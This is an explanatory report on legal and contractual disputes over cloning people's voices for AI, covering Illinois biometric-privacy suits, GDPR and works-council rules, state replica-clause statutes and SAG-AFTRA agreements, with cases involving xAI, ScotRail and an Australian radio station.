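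Google's own research describes the audio tokens that its speech models learn from as capturing speaker characteristics. The plaintiffs in Loevy & Loevy's *Google BIPA Complaint* (2026) say training therefore leaves their voiceprints in the models' parameters, so that "the biometric data and the product are the same thing". This wording has a legal purpose, because some judges have applied the ban on profiting from biometric data only where the product itself contains or passes on that data.

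The proposed class covers anyone whose voice Google took from recordings made in Illinois, including interviewees and people who phoned in to radio programmes. The lawyers think the class has hundreds of thousands of members, so even at $1,000 each the damages could reach hundreds of millions of dollars. They also want Google to disclose the sources of its training recordings, and to destroy or retrain the models.

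Google and Meta asked in the summer for the cases against them to be dismissed, and both requests were still pending in August 2026. *When Does Public Audio Training Become Voiceprint Collection?*, by Kaamel, a company that sells compliance services, summarises Google's three main arguments. Google argues that the plaintiffs cannot show it used their particular recordings, that a natural-sounding product does not prove it made a voiceprint of anyone, and that the plaintiffs do not claim any Google voice would be recognised as theirs. Meta says the case against it rests on speculation about what it used.

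The theory about parameters is the plaintiffs' most ambitious argument, but probably not their strongest. A model trained on ten hours of one narrator, among several hundred thousand hours of audio, may be unable to reproduce or recognise that narrator's voice. An argument based on how the data was prepared looks more promising. Developers often use software that measures voices to sort clips by speaker, as the makers of Alania-2 did. If Google did the same with Dorcus's audiobooks, it measured her voice to distinguish it from others, whatever the model learned later. Google could answer that a group of unnamed clips identifies nobody. Its internal records would help to settle this, but the plaintiffs will probably see them only if the court refuses to dismiss the case.

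In the complaint, the plaintiffs also emphasize that Google's voice-cloning service requires a recorded statement of consent, which they say proves that Google knew how to ask for it. Google could reply that it asks because a clone is made to sound like one known person, while general training is not meant to reproduce a particular voice.

An earlier case suggests when a judge might treat voice data as a voiceprint. A customer sued McDonald's over an AI system that took drive-through orders, and in 2022 a federal judge in Chicago let the voiceprint claim go ahead. According to Kaamel, the judge thought that pitch, volume or accent alone could not identify a person. The claim survived because the customer alleged that the system combined such measurements to recognise repeat visitors. Software that only works out what people are ordering would be much harder to challenge.

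### Delgado v. Meta and the capability to identify

Natalie Delgado, an Illinois Facebook user, sued Meta in 2023 over voice messages, dictation and calls on its Messenger app. Meta replied that it held ordinary recordings and had never used them to identify her. In May 2026 Susan Illston, a federal judge in California, refused to decide the case in Meta's favour without a trial.

Illston held that the Act can apply if a company could identify someone from the voice data, even if it never does. The test came from an earlier case that Meta had won. *Order Re*, a January 2025 ruling on evidence in Delgado's case by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, explains that an appeals court had found that certain numerical "face signatures" fell outside the Act because they could not identify anyone. Delgado, by contrast, had evidence that Meta could link recordings to users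 through their accounts and through systems that estimate likely matches. Illston also rejected Meta's argument that a voiceprint exists only after someone formally enrols their voice, according to Barnes & Thornburg, a law firm that advises employers. She did not say exactly when a recording becomes a voiceprint, and a jury could still find that Meta was unable to identify people from the voice data.

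Meta sought an immediate appeal on whether a recording is a voiceprint just because a company could convert it into other data that identifies the speaker, according to MLex's *Meta seeks quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026). Illston refused the request in July. Meta's question is fair, because cloning software can compute a speaker's vocal characteristics from a few seconds of audio. If that technical ability were enough, nearly every stored voicemail would be a voiceprint. A narrower reading would consider only the systems the company runs and the names or accounts it can connect to the recordings. That reading would still cover many employers, who usually know whose voice is on a work call.

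The Chicago plaintiffs can use the capability test from Delgado's case, but she gave her recordings directly to Meta, and they still have to show that the companies obtained theirs.

Users outside Illinois may find it harder to sue. Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'* reports that in September 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed another voiceprint suit against Meta because the user had agreed to Meta's use of personal data when he opened his account. Ordinary sign-up terms are less likely to satisfy the Illinois Act, which requires companies to state a specific purpose and period.

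### AI notetakers in work meetings

In November 2025, an AI assistant made by Fireflies.AI recorded and transcribed a non-profit group's online meeting that Katelin Cruz attended. She sued the company a month later. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, Cruz claims that the assistant's "speaker recognition" feature made voiceprints of everyone present, including people who had no Fireflies account and had signed nothing. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of BIPA Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2026) lists three more suits against Fireflies.

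These suits target the software company, but Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, warns that a plaintiff could also sue the organisation that chose the tool or benefited from the transcripts, even if an individual employee switched it on. An employer based elsewhere can be sued if someone joins the meeting from Illinois. The firm has an interest in selling advice on the subject, but the risk seems real, because a notetaker that puts the right name beside each remark, meeting after meeting, comes much closer to identifying people than a general speech model does.

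An employer can turn off speaker recognition or get written releases before a meeting. It can require its own staff to sign, but not customers or job applicants. It should also find out whether the software company keeps recordings to train its own models, because a release for transcription may not cover training.

Other states offer workers less. Texas also requires consent before a company captures a voiceprint for a commercial purpose, but only the state's attorney general can sue. Since July 2025, Colorado has let employers require staff to consent to biometric collection for only a few purposes, such as controlling access to buildings and recording working hours, and training a voice model is not one of them.

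### The voice on Scotland's trains

European data protection law begins with a broader category than the voiceprint. A dispute over train announcements in Scotland shows why that matters.

In May 2025 Gayanne Potter, a Scottish voice-over artist, said publicly that "Iona", the synthetic announcer on ScotRail's trains, was based on her voice. The speech technology company ReadSpeaker had created Iona from recordings she made in 2021. Potter said she had understood the recordings were for accessibility and e-learning products, and that she had never agreed to her voice being used for train announcements. ReadSpeaker said its contract with her covered the use. ScotRail at first defended the voice but later agreed to replace it, without a court ruling on the dispute.

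British law has no general right of publicity, so Potter could not bring the kind of claim that Lehrman and Sage brought in New York. But the United Kingdom kept its own version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) when it left the Union. Potter's recordings count as personal data under it because ReadSpeaker knew whose they were. The synthetic voice probably does too, if people who know Potter can recognise her in it.

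Under the GDPR, a voice becomes biometric data when technical processing produces measurements that can identify the speaker. The strictest rules apply only when an organisation processes those measurements *for the purpose* of identifying someone. A bank that checks callers by their voices has that purpose, but ReadSpeaker already knew who Potter was and wanted to reproduce her voice. Even without that purpose, an organisation must follow the GDPR's ordinary rules and have a legal basis for the processing. In Illinois, by contrast, a claim can fail entirely if the company made no voiceprint.

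The legal basis would have affected Potter's power to stop ReadSpeaker from using her recordings. If ReadSpeaker relied on consent, she could withdraw it at any time, at least for future use. If it relied on needing the recordings to carry out a contract with her, she could not end the use just by changing her mind. The argument would then be about what the contract required and whether ReadSpeaker had explained it properly.

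In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, also considered whether a trained model itself contains personal data. It concluded that a trained model is not automatically anonymous, and gave the example of a model fine-tuned on one person's recordings to mimic their voice. To treat a general model as anonymous, its developer has to show that attempts to extract a particular person's data are very unlikely to succeed. This approach is more cautious than the theory in the Google complaint because it depends on testing each model.

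### Why an employee's consent may not count

Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, and regulators doubt that employees can freely consent to a request from their employer. The European Data Protection Board's 2020 guidelines on consent advise employers not to rely on it for most data processing at work. An employee may fear the consequences of refusing even if the employer never threatens any.

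The guidelines allow exceptions where employees can refuse without adverse consequences. In one example, a film crew wants to film part of an office, and employees who would rather not appear get equivalent desks elsewhere for the day. An employer could do the same for a voice model by asking for volunteers and giving those who decline the same work and pay. It would still have to plan for volunteers who later withdraw their consent. In Illinois, by contrast, an employer can make a signed release a condition of the job.

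European employers therefore look for another legal basis. They can argue that a contract makes using the data necessary, but this basis is narrow. A company needs a narrator's recording to make the safety video it hired the narrator for, but it does not usually need to train a model on it. "Legitimate interests" is a more flexible basis. The employer must have a lawful aim, need the data to achieve it, and show that the employee's interests do not outweigh its own. This balance depends partly on what employees could reasonably expect when they made the recordings. Employees also have a right to object.

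A call centre might be able to rely on legitimate interests if it uses recorded calls to help its internal transcription software understand regional accents, provided it tells staff and limits access. It would have much more trouble justifying a voice clone of its best agent that takes over the agent's calls. If it processes voiceprints to identify people, it also needs one of a short list of further grounds, such as explicit consent, which brings back the original problem with consent.

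A German appeals court accepted legitimate interests as a legal basis for AI training in May 2025, when it refused to stop Meta from using adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Employers should be careful about relying on the decision, because it was a preliminary ruling about posts that people had chosen to make public, and those people could opt out without their employer knowing.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to state that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest. The proposal would keep the balancing test and give people an unconditional right to object to this use of their data. That right could protect employees better than the present one, which an employer can sometimes override by showing compelling reasons. Employees may still be reluctant to use it openly.

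### What a works council can demand

In many European countries employees can also act together through a works council, an elected body that represents a company's staff and is separate from a union. German councils have some of the strongest powers. A German employer needs the council's agreement before it introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, even if it does not intend to monitor anyone. Software that records and analyses calls would normally need this agreement. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides. The council can also bring in an expert on AI, normally at the employer's expense.

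The works council's power applies to monitoring, so it may not cover AI training on its own. In January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg rejected a council's attempt to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the employer could not see what they typed. Copying old audio files to a developer might not count as monitoring either. But the employer needs the council's agreement for the system that records the calls, and the council can use that to bargain over what happens to the recordings later. It could ask for a ban on voice cloning, a deletion date, or a promise that any model stays inside the company.

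A works council agreement can set detailed rules for using employees' data, but it cannot set a lower standard than the GDPR. The EU's highest court confirmed this in December 2024 and said that judges must be able to review such agreements fully. An employee can therefore still challenge a use of their voice that the council has approved.

### Employees' privacy rights in California

California comes closest to the European approach among American states. Since January 2023, its consumer privacy law has given employees, job applicants and contractors the same rights as customers. The law covers larger for-profit businesses and those that trade heavily in personal data. A narrator at such a company can ask what personal data the company holds, get a copy, and request deletion, though there are many exceptions. The narrator can also tell the company not to sell the data, which could stop it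 from selling identifiable voice recordings to an AI developer.

The law's definition of biometric information includes voice recordings from which someone could extract a voiceprint, which partly avoids the problem in Delgado's case. But it covers them only if the business uses or intends to use them to establish identity. Biometric data used this way counts as sensitive, and employees can restrict some uses of it.

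Unlike the GDPR, California law does not require an employer to have a legal basis before it trains a model. The employer must tell employees what data it collects and why. Its use of the data must be reasonably necessary and proportionate to those purposes, or to another disclosed purpose that is compatible with them. If a notice mentions only quality control, an employee has a good argument that it does not cover building a commercial voice product.

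Regulations in force since January 2026 add a duty to assess risks before using personal data to train certain systems. These include technology that identifies people from their physical characteristics and software meant to make significant decisions about them, such as whether to hire or dismiss them. An ordinary text-to-speech model does not clearly fall into either group.

The California law's main weakness for workers is enforcement. Individuals can sue only over some data breaches, and otherwise have to rely on the state's privacy agency or attorney general to act. A California narrator may therefore have more legal rights than one in Illinois but find it harder to get any money.

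## Getting consent from someone who depends on the job

Most of these laws let a company go ahead once the person agrees, but a worker who needs the job may agree to almost anything. In *Artificial Intelligence and Consent* (2024), a bulletin for screen actors, SAG-AFTRA says a producer can refuse to hire someone who won't consent to a digital replica. This is because producers can turn people down for any reason the law does not prohibit, and the law generally doesn't protect people who refuse a scan.

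Consent still limits what a producer may do with a replica, even if the actor needed the job too much to refuse. The actor signs a description of how the producer will use the replica, and the producer has to ask again before using it differently. Actors also now learn about scans beforehand, so they can ask for more money or look for other work. Producers made scans a condition of work before the union's 2023 agreement too, but actors sometimes found out only on set.

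### Whether disclosure and pay are enough

Workers often accept unwelcome conditions, such as night shifts and long trips away from home, for money. One view is that agreeing to a voice clone is no different. If the company explains what it will do and pays properly, the worker is the best judge of whether the deal is worth it. A legal ban would also stop narrators who want to license a clone and spend the time saved on other work.

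Requiring higher pay for replicas can also give a company less reason to push for one. Under the union's 2025 contract for commercials, an advertiser that uses a replica in place of a live performance owes the performer at least 1.5 times the normal session fee, plus the usual fees for running the advertisement, according to ILN IP Insider (2025). The advertiser may still save on studio time.

The main argument on the other side is that the price exists because a union negotiated it. An employee whose manager asks for a voice sample has little bargaining power, especially if a colleague will agree for less. One worker's consent can also harm colleagues who never sign anything. A call centre that clones one willing agent could cut the shifts of twenty others, and paying that agent well would not help them. Only a collective agreement or a legal ban can protect them, because it covers everyone.

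Equity, the British actors' union, tested support for collective refusal by asking 7,000 film and television performers whether they would be prepared to refuse scans on set to get better AI terms. About three quarters voted, and 99.6% said yes, according to the law firm Wiggin's *AI in Film and TV*. The ballot was only indicative, so it gave members no legal right to take industrial action, according to IBC. In November 2026 the producers' trade body, Pact, offered a three-year deal with protections for digital likenesses, and Equity recommended it to almost 8,000 members in a vote that closed on 30 November (Creamer, 2026, *Equity secures AI protections for performers*). Equity's general secretary gave members' willingness to take action part of the credit for the deal.

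A union can also restrict when a company may ask for consent. The 2026 American screen agreement requires producers to have an "articulable business reason" before scanning a performer, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*. This requirement is easy to meet, but it should discourage producers from scanning an entire cast just in case. Most American workers have no union to negotiate such limits.

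Disclosure and fair pay seem a reasonable standard for a freelancer with other clients. Lehrman and Sage asked Lovo's buyers how the recordings would be used, and an honest answer would have let them refuse or charge more. The standard works much less well for employees who would risk their jobs by refusing. European regulators doubt that employees can consent freely for the same reason.

### What three states refuse to enforce

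California, New York and Illinois allow replica clauses but refuse to enforce some of the vaguest ones. California's law, AB 2602, became *Labor Code section 927* in January 2025. It covers any agreement for personal or professional services, so it applies well beyond film. The law firm Proskauer thinks it could cover contracts for video games, advertisements and text-to-speech services.

A clause is unenforceable in California only if all three of these statements are true:

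1. It lets the company use a digital replica in place of work the person would otherwise have done in person.
2. It has no reasonably specific description of the intended uses.
3. The person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights nor a union whose collective agreement expressly deals with replicas.

A company can therefore keep its clause enforceable either by describing the uses or by negotiating with the performer's lawyer or union. Miller, Trowell and Vallens (2025) read the law the same way in *Lights, Camera, Legislation*. *AB 2602* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, describes a stricter rule under which even a specific clause would fail if the performer had no representation. The enacted wording does not support that rule, so a narrator with no lawyer can validly sign a clear clause that lets a voice clone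 do the narrator's future work.

The statute also makes an exception for uses that fit both the contract and the "fundamental character" of the original recording. Fixing a mispronounced word in the safety video would surely qualify, no matter how vague the clause is. An employer might argue that a new safety video in the same calm voice also qualifies, and the statute does not clearly rule this out.

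The New York State Senate's *Contracts for the creation and use of digital replicas* (2025) sets nearly the same test, although a stray "not" makes its condition about lawyers hard to follow. Illinois passed its version in August 2024 without the exception for consistent uses. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0282* added that exception, effective January 2026, and limited the law to performances recorded since then.

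| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced work | Work the person would have done in person | Same | Same |
| Description of uses | Reasonably specific, unless the use fits the contract and original recording | Same | Same |
| Lawyer | Negotiated the replica rights; clear and conspicuous terms, signed or initialled | Apparently the same | Negotiated the replica rights; terms in a written agreement |
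| Union | Agreement expressly deals with replicas | Same | Same |
| What counts as a replica | Highly realistic and readily identifiable as the person | A layperson could not readily tell it from the real person | A reasonable observer would believe the person performed |
| Which deals | Performances recorded since January 2025, even under older contracts | Contracts made or changed since January 2025 | Contracts made after 9 August 2024, for performances recorded since January 2026 |
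| Reaches training | No | No | No |

The definition of a replica in the Illinois column comes from the original law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0830*.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2602* (2024), as introduced that February, would have applied the same test to clauses that let a company train generative AI on a person's voice and likeness. It would also have covered old contracts and required companies to tell affected workers that their clauses were void. By the committee hearing in April, the bill no longer covered training. The Chamber of Commerce had objected to applying the bill to old contracts, and the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big studios, had complained that the bill dealt with a matter for collective bargaining. The committee accepted many of the association's changes, including the phrase "reasonably specific description",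 which comes from the actors' 2023 agreement. Workers who have never belonged to a union therefore got a weaker form of a protection that actors had won by striking.

None of the three statutes sets a penalty. If a clause fails, the company loses the permission it gave, and the worker has to sue under some other law, such as the right of publicity. In California and Illinois any exclusivity terms survive, so a narrator could defeat the replica clause and still be unable to license a clone to anyone else.

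### A broad clause and a narrow one

Suppose the narrator's employer offers this clause: "The narrator grants the company the right to use the narrator's actual or simulated likeness and voice, in all media, in perpetuity, for no additional payment." The California committee quotes a real contract that goes further and applies "throughout the universe". The narrator's lawyer proposes a narrower clause.

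| Point | Broad clause | Narrow clause |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Anything | Narrating updates to the staff safety videos |
| Named model or project | None | One voice model, fine-tuned on a listed set of recordings |
| Training or replica | "Simulated" suggests a replica; nothing on training | This model and its voice only; no other training |
| Internal or commercial | Both | Staff videos only; no sale, licensing or advertising |
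| Term | Forever | Two years |
| Pay | Nothing extra | The narrator's usual rate for each finished minute |
| Transfer to a buyer | No restriction | Only with the narrator's new written consent |
| Withdrawal | No right to withdraw | On 30 days' notice; the company deletes the model but keeps finished videos |
| After death | "In perpetuity" suggests use continues | Permission ends and the company deletes the model |

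If the narrator had signed the broad clause without a lawyer or union, all three states would normally refuse to enforce it for a clone reading scripts the narrator would otherwise have read, because "all media" does not describe how the clone would be used. The same words could be enforceable if the narrator had a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights and made the terms clear. SAG-AFTRA tells members in its *FAQs on AI* that fine print about a "simulated likeness and voice" is void because employers must bargain with the union over replicas, but it admits that no arbitrator has ruled on the point.

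The line about training needs the most care because the statutes do not help with it. The employer could argue that permission to use a voice in "all media" includes training a model on it, and the narrator could answer that using a voice means letting an audience hear it. A court might accept either reading, so the narrow clause expressly rules out other training. If the employer plans to measure the voice, it may also need a written release under Illinois's biometric law. Miller and colleagues advise companies to get this biometric consent even from performers who have a lawyer or a union.

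None of the three statutes sets a maximum term or a minimum price. A clause that lets a voice clone narrate every safety video forever for one dollar might well be specific enough to satisfy them. The narrator has to negotiate any limits on term or price.

A contract's terms on transferring a replica become important if the company fails, as Lovo did. SAG-AFTRA says that a buyer of a bankrupt studio would need an actor's fresh consent to use a replica, because actors consent project by project, though it warns that bankruptcy law may create exceptions. The 2026 screen agreement adds restrictions on transferring replicas and rules on keeping them secure, according to the law firm Jackson Lewis. Workers outside the union have only the transfer clause in their own contracts.

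A right to withdraw is practical here because the company can delete a model fine-tuned on one voice. If it had used the recordings to help train a general model, deleting them would not undo the training. Letting the company keep its finished videos is a fair compromise, since otherwise one withdrawal could force it to remake its whole safety course.

A good clause also limits what the replica may say or do. Under the commercials contract, an advertiser needs further written consent to change a performer's hair colour, mouth movements or voice, or to show the performer nude, unless the original agreement explicitly allowed it. The narrator might add a term that the clone will not be used to announce redundancies.

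### xAI's request for faces and voices

In April 2025 a lawyer for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, told a group of staff that the company needed their faces and voices to teach animated avatars to behave more like people. Most were "AI tutors", who train the company's chatbot, Grok, through tasks such as rating its answers. The Wall Street Journal used company documents and a transcript to report on the meeting, and Gizmodo's *xAI Employees Were Reportedly Compelled to Give Biometric Data* summarises its findings.

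xAI had asked the tutors to sign a form giving it a "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, sub-licensable, royalty-free" licence to their likenesses. At the meeting nobody told them clearly whether they could refuse. Several asked whether they could take their consent back, and the project leader told them to raise any concerns with the contacts listed on a slide, according to MediaPost's *Musk Reportedly Used Employees' Biometric Data To Train xAI Companion*. A week later the company sent a note calling such data "a job requirement".

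In July xAI released Ani, an anime-style companion that users could dress in lingerie and prompt to talk about sex. Some tutors who had supplied data were uncomfortable with how sexual the character was. xAI responded to the Journal's story with "Legacy Media Lies".

The form was about as broad as a licence can be, but California's statute probably wouldn't void it, because no tutor would otherwise have played Ani in person and a cartoon that nobody recognises as a particular tutor is not a digital replica. The tutors' stronger complaints are that the company told them too little about what the data was for and made providing it compulsory after they had signed. Biometric law might help with the first complaint, depending on where they worked, but even in Illinois an employer can make a properly worded release a condition of the job.

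According to Fortune (2026), Musk told SpaceX staff in August 2026 that the company would train Grok on the "sum total" of its information, including their work. SpaceX did not publicly say which kinds of employee data it would use.

### The radio host from the finance department

For about six months, a Sydney radio station called CADA broadcast four hours of hip hop each weekday with a host named Thy. In April 2025 the Australian press revealed that Thy was a voice clone. The real Thy worked in the finance department of ARN, the station's owner. According to radioinfo, ARN used her first name, voice and photograph, and AI also generated what the host said.

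ElevenLabs, which supplied the technology, says that the employee consented and that the clone was live within an hour of ARN uploading her samples. ARN called the project a trial that had "reinforced the unique value that personalities bring". In their statements, neither company mentions what she was paid, how long the permission lasted or whether she could withdraw it, so it is unclear whether she got a good deal.

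The show's page did not tell listeners that the host was AI-generated. Other staff also had reason to worry, because ARN had recently made dozens of people redundant. One commentator, Coombes, doubted that the clone saved money, estimating that a casual presenter for the shift would cost about A$35,000 a year and guessing that ARN's ElevenLabs subscription cost about the same (Startup Daily).

In response, Australia has required commercial radio stations since mid-2026 to tell listeners when a synthetic voice hosts a regular programme or a news broadcast, according to the broadcasting regulator ACMA's *New commercial radio code now in effect* (2026). The rule does not cover streaming, advertisements, or weather and traffic updates, AAP reports. It also gives no new rights to an employee whose voice a station clones, or to the presenter who might otherwise have worked the shift.

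The American replica statutes would probably not have helped Thy either. They protect people from clauses that let a replica do work they would otherwise have done, and a finance employee would not otherwise have hosted a hip hop show. Someone cloned for a job outside their own may therefore have less protection than a professional presenter. If the clone is recognisable, the right of publicity still applies, and the case then depends on what the employee signed.

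### Signs of a consent likely to fail

Some defects make a consent unenforceable. Others leave it valid but too narrow for what the company did. A worker, union officer or judge should look for these:

- The document covers all technologies and all media but names no use. This is the classic failure under the replica statutes if the person also had no lawyer or union.
- The company described one purpose and pursued another, as Lovo allegedly did.
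- The permission covers a recording, and the company made a clone or trained a model. Agreeing to appear in a training video is not obviously agreeing to either.
- The wrong person agreed, such as an employer that owns the recording but has no say over the voice.
- There is no written purpose or retention period for voice measurements, which Illinois requires even when the speaker was happy to take part.
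- The consent is buried in a standard contract. Under the actors' agreements, even a paragraph in bold is not enough without a separate signature.
- The company asked after it had made the clone, or when the worker had no time to get advice. This does not automatically void a signature in the United States, but it supports an argument that the worker did not understand the deal or had no real choice.
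- Nobody can say what would have happened to a worker who refused, which matters most in Europe.

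## What actors' agreements require and pay for a digital replica

Unlike the state replica statutes, SAG-AFTRA's collective agreements set minimum pay for digital replicas. They also set how much notice a performer gets and what a company may later do with the replica. A narrator whose employer hasn't signed one of these agreements can't rely on its terms, but can still ask for the same terms when negotiating.

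Actors won most of these rules by striking. In July 2023 screen actors went on strike against the major studios and streaming services, which bargain together as the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP). The actors' new agreement took effect on 9 November, the day the strike ended, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Releases Summary of Agreement, Including Details on AI Protections*. Video game performers struck in July 2024, mainly over AI, and approved a new contract almost a year later. Advertisers reached a deal with actors in April 2025 without a strike. The Joint Policy Committee's *Client Alert 2025 JPC SAG AFTR Commercials Contracts* (2025), written for the advertisers' side, calls it the first major deal since 2022 that SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, has reached without striking.

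### The 2023 rules for film and television

SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023) defines an employment-based digital replica as one that a producer makes in connection with an actor's job on a film or series. An independently created digital replica is made outside that job. For example, an actor might license a voice model they own for a film they never work on.

The producer owns any replica it makes in the course of employing an actor, but needs consent to use it. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), a bulletin for members, compares this to residuals, the further payments a producer owes actors when a film or episode it owns reaches a new market.

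A producer who wants to scan an actor must give 48 hours' notice, or give notice when hiring the actor if the scan is less than 48 hours away. The actor must consent by separately signing or initialing a passage that stands out from the rest of the contract. Scanning counts as work. If the actor comes in only for the scan, the producer owes a full day's pay, or half a day's pay for a session of up to four hours scheduled to suit the actor.

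The producer also needs consent to put the replica in material the actor did not perform, and must give a "reasonably specific description" of the use. To use the replica in any other film, the producer must ask again and bargain over pay, and it can't do this when it first hires the actor. The exception is a planned series such as a trilogy, where the producer may ask at first hiring if it names each film and describes the use in each. It must then also employ the actor on the later films, unless the actor has died.

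Producers can edit a scene without the actor's consent if it stays "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded", and they need no consent for routine work on make-up, costume, noise and timing. They can also adapt a film for a particular market, for instance by replacing dialogue about a plane crash in the airline version. The consent and pay rules for using a scanned replica do not cover stunts that would seriously endanger a person, or scenes in which nobody could recognise the actor, such as when the character is masked. The replica rules do not apply at all to performance capture, in which an actor's movements and expressions animate a digital character. The rules for independently created replicas also exempt uses that the First Amendment protects, including satire and biographical films.

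Disputes go to arbitration, where the only remedy is money. An arbitrator can make a studio pay for using a replica without permission, but can't make it cut the scene.

### Pay for three replica days

When a producer uses a replica for scenes that the actor would otherwise have performed in person, it must estimate in good faith, using objective criteria, how many days those scenes would have taken to shoot. It pays the actor's usual daily rate or the union minimum, whichever is higher, for each day. The estimate leaves out overtime, so a scene that would have kept the actor on set until midnight counts as an ordinary day.

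If an actor on minimum pay works for one day on a feature film and their replica then does the equivalent of three more, the producer owes the actor four days' pay. The day rate since July 2026 is $1,283, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *SAG-AFTRA Theatrical Wage Table* (2026), so the producer owes 3 × $1,283 = $3,849 for the replica and $5,132 in total. Hiring the same actor for a whole week would have cost $4,456. Using the replica therefore costs more in wages, although the producer may still save on sets, travel and crew. The actor also earns residuals on the replica's scenes if they stay in the finished film.

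The same three days can be worth much less to other actors, or much more.

| Actor | Pay for the replica's three days |
|---|---|
| Hired by the day at the minimum rate | $3,849 |
| Hired by the day at $2,000 | $6,000 |
| Hired by the week, with time left in that week for the scenes | Nothing extra |
| On a high flat fee for the whole film, known as Schedule F | Nothing extra |
| Background actor whose replica stays in the background | Nothing extra |
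| Background actor whose replica plays a principal role | $3,849 |

The producer also owes nothing extra if the replica appears only in a scene the actor performed in person. The contract's example is a producer who films an actor in the front seat of a car and later moves the actor to the back seat digitally.

Background actors get some protection in return for the missing pay. A producer may not use a person's replica to avoid hiring that person. It also may not use replicas to fill the places reserved for union extras, up to 25 a day on a television production and 85 on a feature film. A film producer shooting a stadium scene must therefore still hire 85 union extras, but can use software to create the rest of the crowd.

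### Members' objections and the studios' case

While picketing, some SAG-AFTRA members had called for a ban on AI. In its FAQs on the deal, the union gives two main reasons for not seeking one. Federal labour law requires employers to bargain over subjects such as wages and working conditions but lets them decline to discuss others, and AI involves both kinds. A ban also would not have bound companies without a union contract, which could presumably have used AI to undercut those that had signed.

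The studios argued largely from existing practice. According to the 2023 text, they had long used digital tools to replicate and alter voices and likenesses, and could continue to do so. SAG-AFTRA similarly explained the dubbing exemption by noting that earlier agreements already allowed producers to dub films. This argument is fair for removing a cough from a soundtrack but much weaker for a replica that speaks a whole role in Spanish in the original actor's voice, because ordinary dubbing employs another actor.

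Members also asked whether the word "reasonably" would let producers give vague descriptions. The union was confident that arbitrators would insist on specific ones. It conceded that during a strike a studio could keep using a replica in any way the actor had already approved, but denied that this would weaken the strike. A studio with enough approved replicas could still have finished some scenes while the cast picketed. In the next round of talks, the union bargained for changes on both dubbing and strikes, which suggests that members had been right to worry.

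### What changed in 2026

Actors reached the new screen agreement without a strike. Negotiations ran from 9 February to 2 May 2026 with a six-week break, according to AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026). Members approved the deal on 4 June, and it runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030. Martin Cid Magazine's *SAG-AFTRA ratify AMPTP deal* (2026), crediting Deadline, puts the vote at 91.42% in favour on a turnout of 19.25%, which means fewer than one in five eligible members voted for it. The 2023 deal passed with about 78% in favour on a turnout of about 38%.

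The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out the AI terms. The first extends the definition of an employment-based replica to "no scan" replicas, which a studio builds from footage it shot for the film, without scanning the actor. These now bring the same rights to consent and pay as other employment-based replicas. The old definition required the actor's "physical participation" in making the replica, so a studio could have argued that a no-scan replica was not employment-based. Such a replica was not independently created either, because the actor had worked on the film.

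The meaning of "scripted" also changed. Producers needed no consent for alterations that kept a scene substantially as scripted, so they could in theory have rewritten the script after filming and altered the performance to match. Now a script counts only if the actor received it by the last day of filming the scene.

In 2023, an actor could agree to any fee for an independently created replica, as long as the producer made pension and health contributions on it. The 2026 agreement sets the day rate of $1,283 as the minimum and adds residuals wherever a live performance would have earned them. This mainly helps actors with little bargaining power, and it may not help them much, because the agents' summary lists no higher minimum for a longer performance. A replica that appears throughout a film might cost no more up front than one that appears in a single scene.

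Producers will need consent before they use a replica to dub a performance into another language, but only for productions that start filming on or after 1 July 2027. Until then, the 2023 exemption applies.

During a strike, a producer may not use a replica if the use requires consent and the actor could refuse to work, even if the actor consented before the strike.

SAG-AFTRA told members in 2024 that the agreement contained nothing on how studios should store replicas. Producers must now limit access to people with a legitimate business need and make commercially reasonable efforts to prevent copying. A producer that sells a replica remains responsible for the actor's rights, even if the buyer can't pay. It is released only if the union accepts that the buyer is financially sound and the buyer promises in writing to honour those rights, including the right to arbitration. The union has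 21 days to respond and can't unreasonably refuse.

Producers may not depict a child's replica nude or in simulated sex. They may use fingerprints, palm prints or iris scans only for purposes related to the production or for security systems such as fingerprint locks. They now need a business reason to scan an actor, but they don't automatically have to tell the actor what it is, so an actor who suspects there isn't a good one will have to ask.

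### When a studio may invent an actor

A synthetic performer resembles nobody in particular, so there is no individual to ask for consent. The 2023 agreement instead required a producer that wanted to use one in place of a human to notify the union and bargain in good faith over "appropriate consideration, if any". The words "if any" meant that the talks could end without payment.

The 2026 agreement shortens the name to "Synthetic". In it, producers accept a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and state that they do not intend to use a Synthetic in a role that a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. They have to compare the Synthetic with a digital replica as well as with a person on set. For example, if a studio wants a barman who ages eighty years in a single shot, it could use a digital replica of an actor, so it would need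 some further reason to use a Synthetic.

Insiders quoted in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* say the two sides did not define "significant additional value". An arbitrator will probably have to decide whether saving money counts. The phrase refers to value "to the motion picture", which suggests something an audience would see or hear, but a studio could argue that money saved on a minor role pays for a better film.

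The union can enforce the rule about what producers "intend", though its wording also looks weak. The union can ask an arbitrator for more than the wages a human actor would have earned. If it could seek only those wages, a studio that broke the rule and lost would pay about the same as one that hired an actor. SAG-AFTRA's president, Sean Astin, called the whole agreement "a very strong deal that builds on the gains of 2023", as quoted in Screen Global Production's *SAG-AFTRA reveals details of new four-year deal with producers* (2026). The agreement's rules on Synthetics are certainly stronger than those in the previous one, but nobody can say how much stronger until someone tests them.

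### Video games

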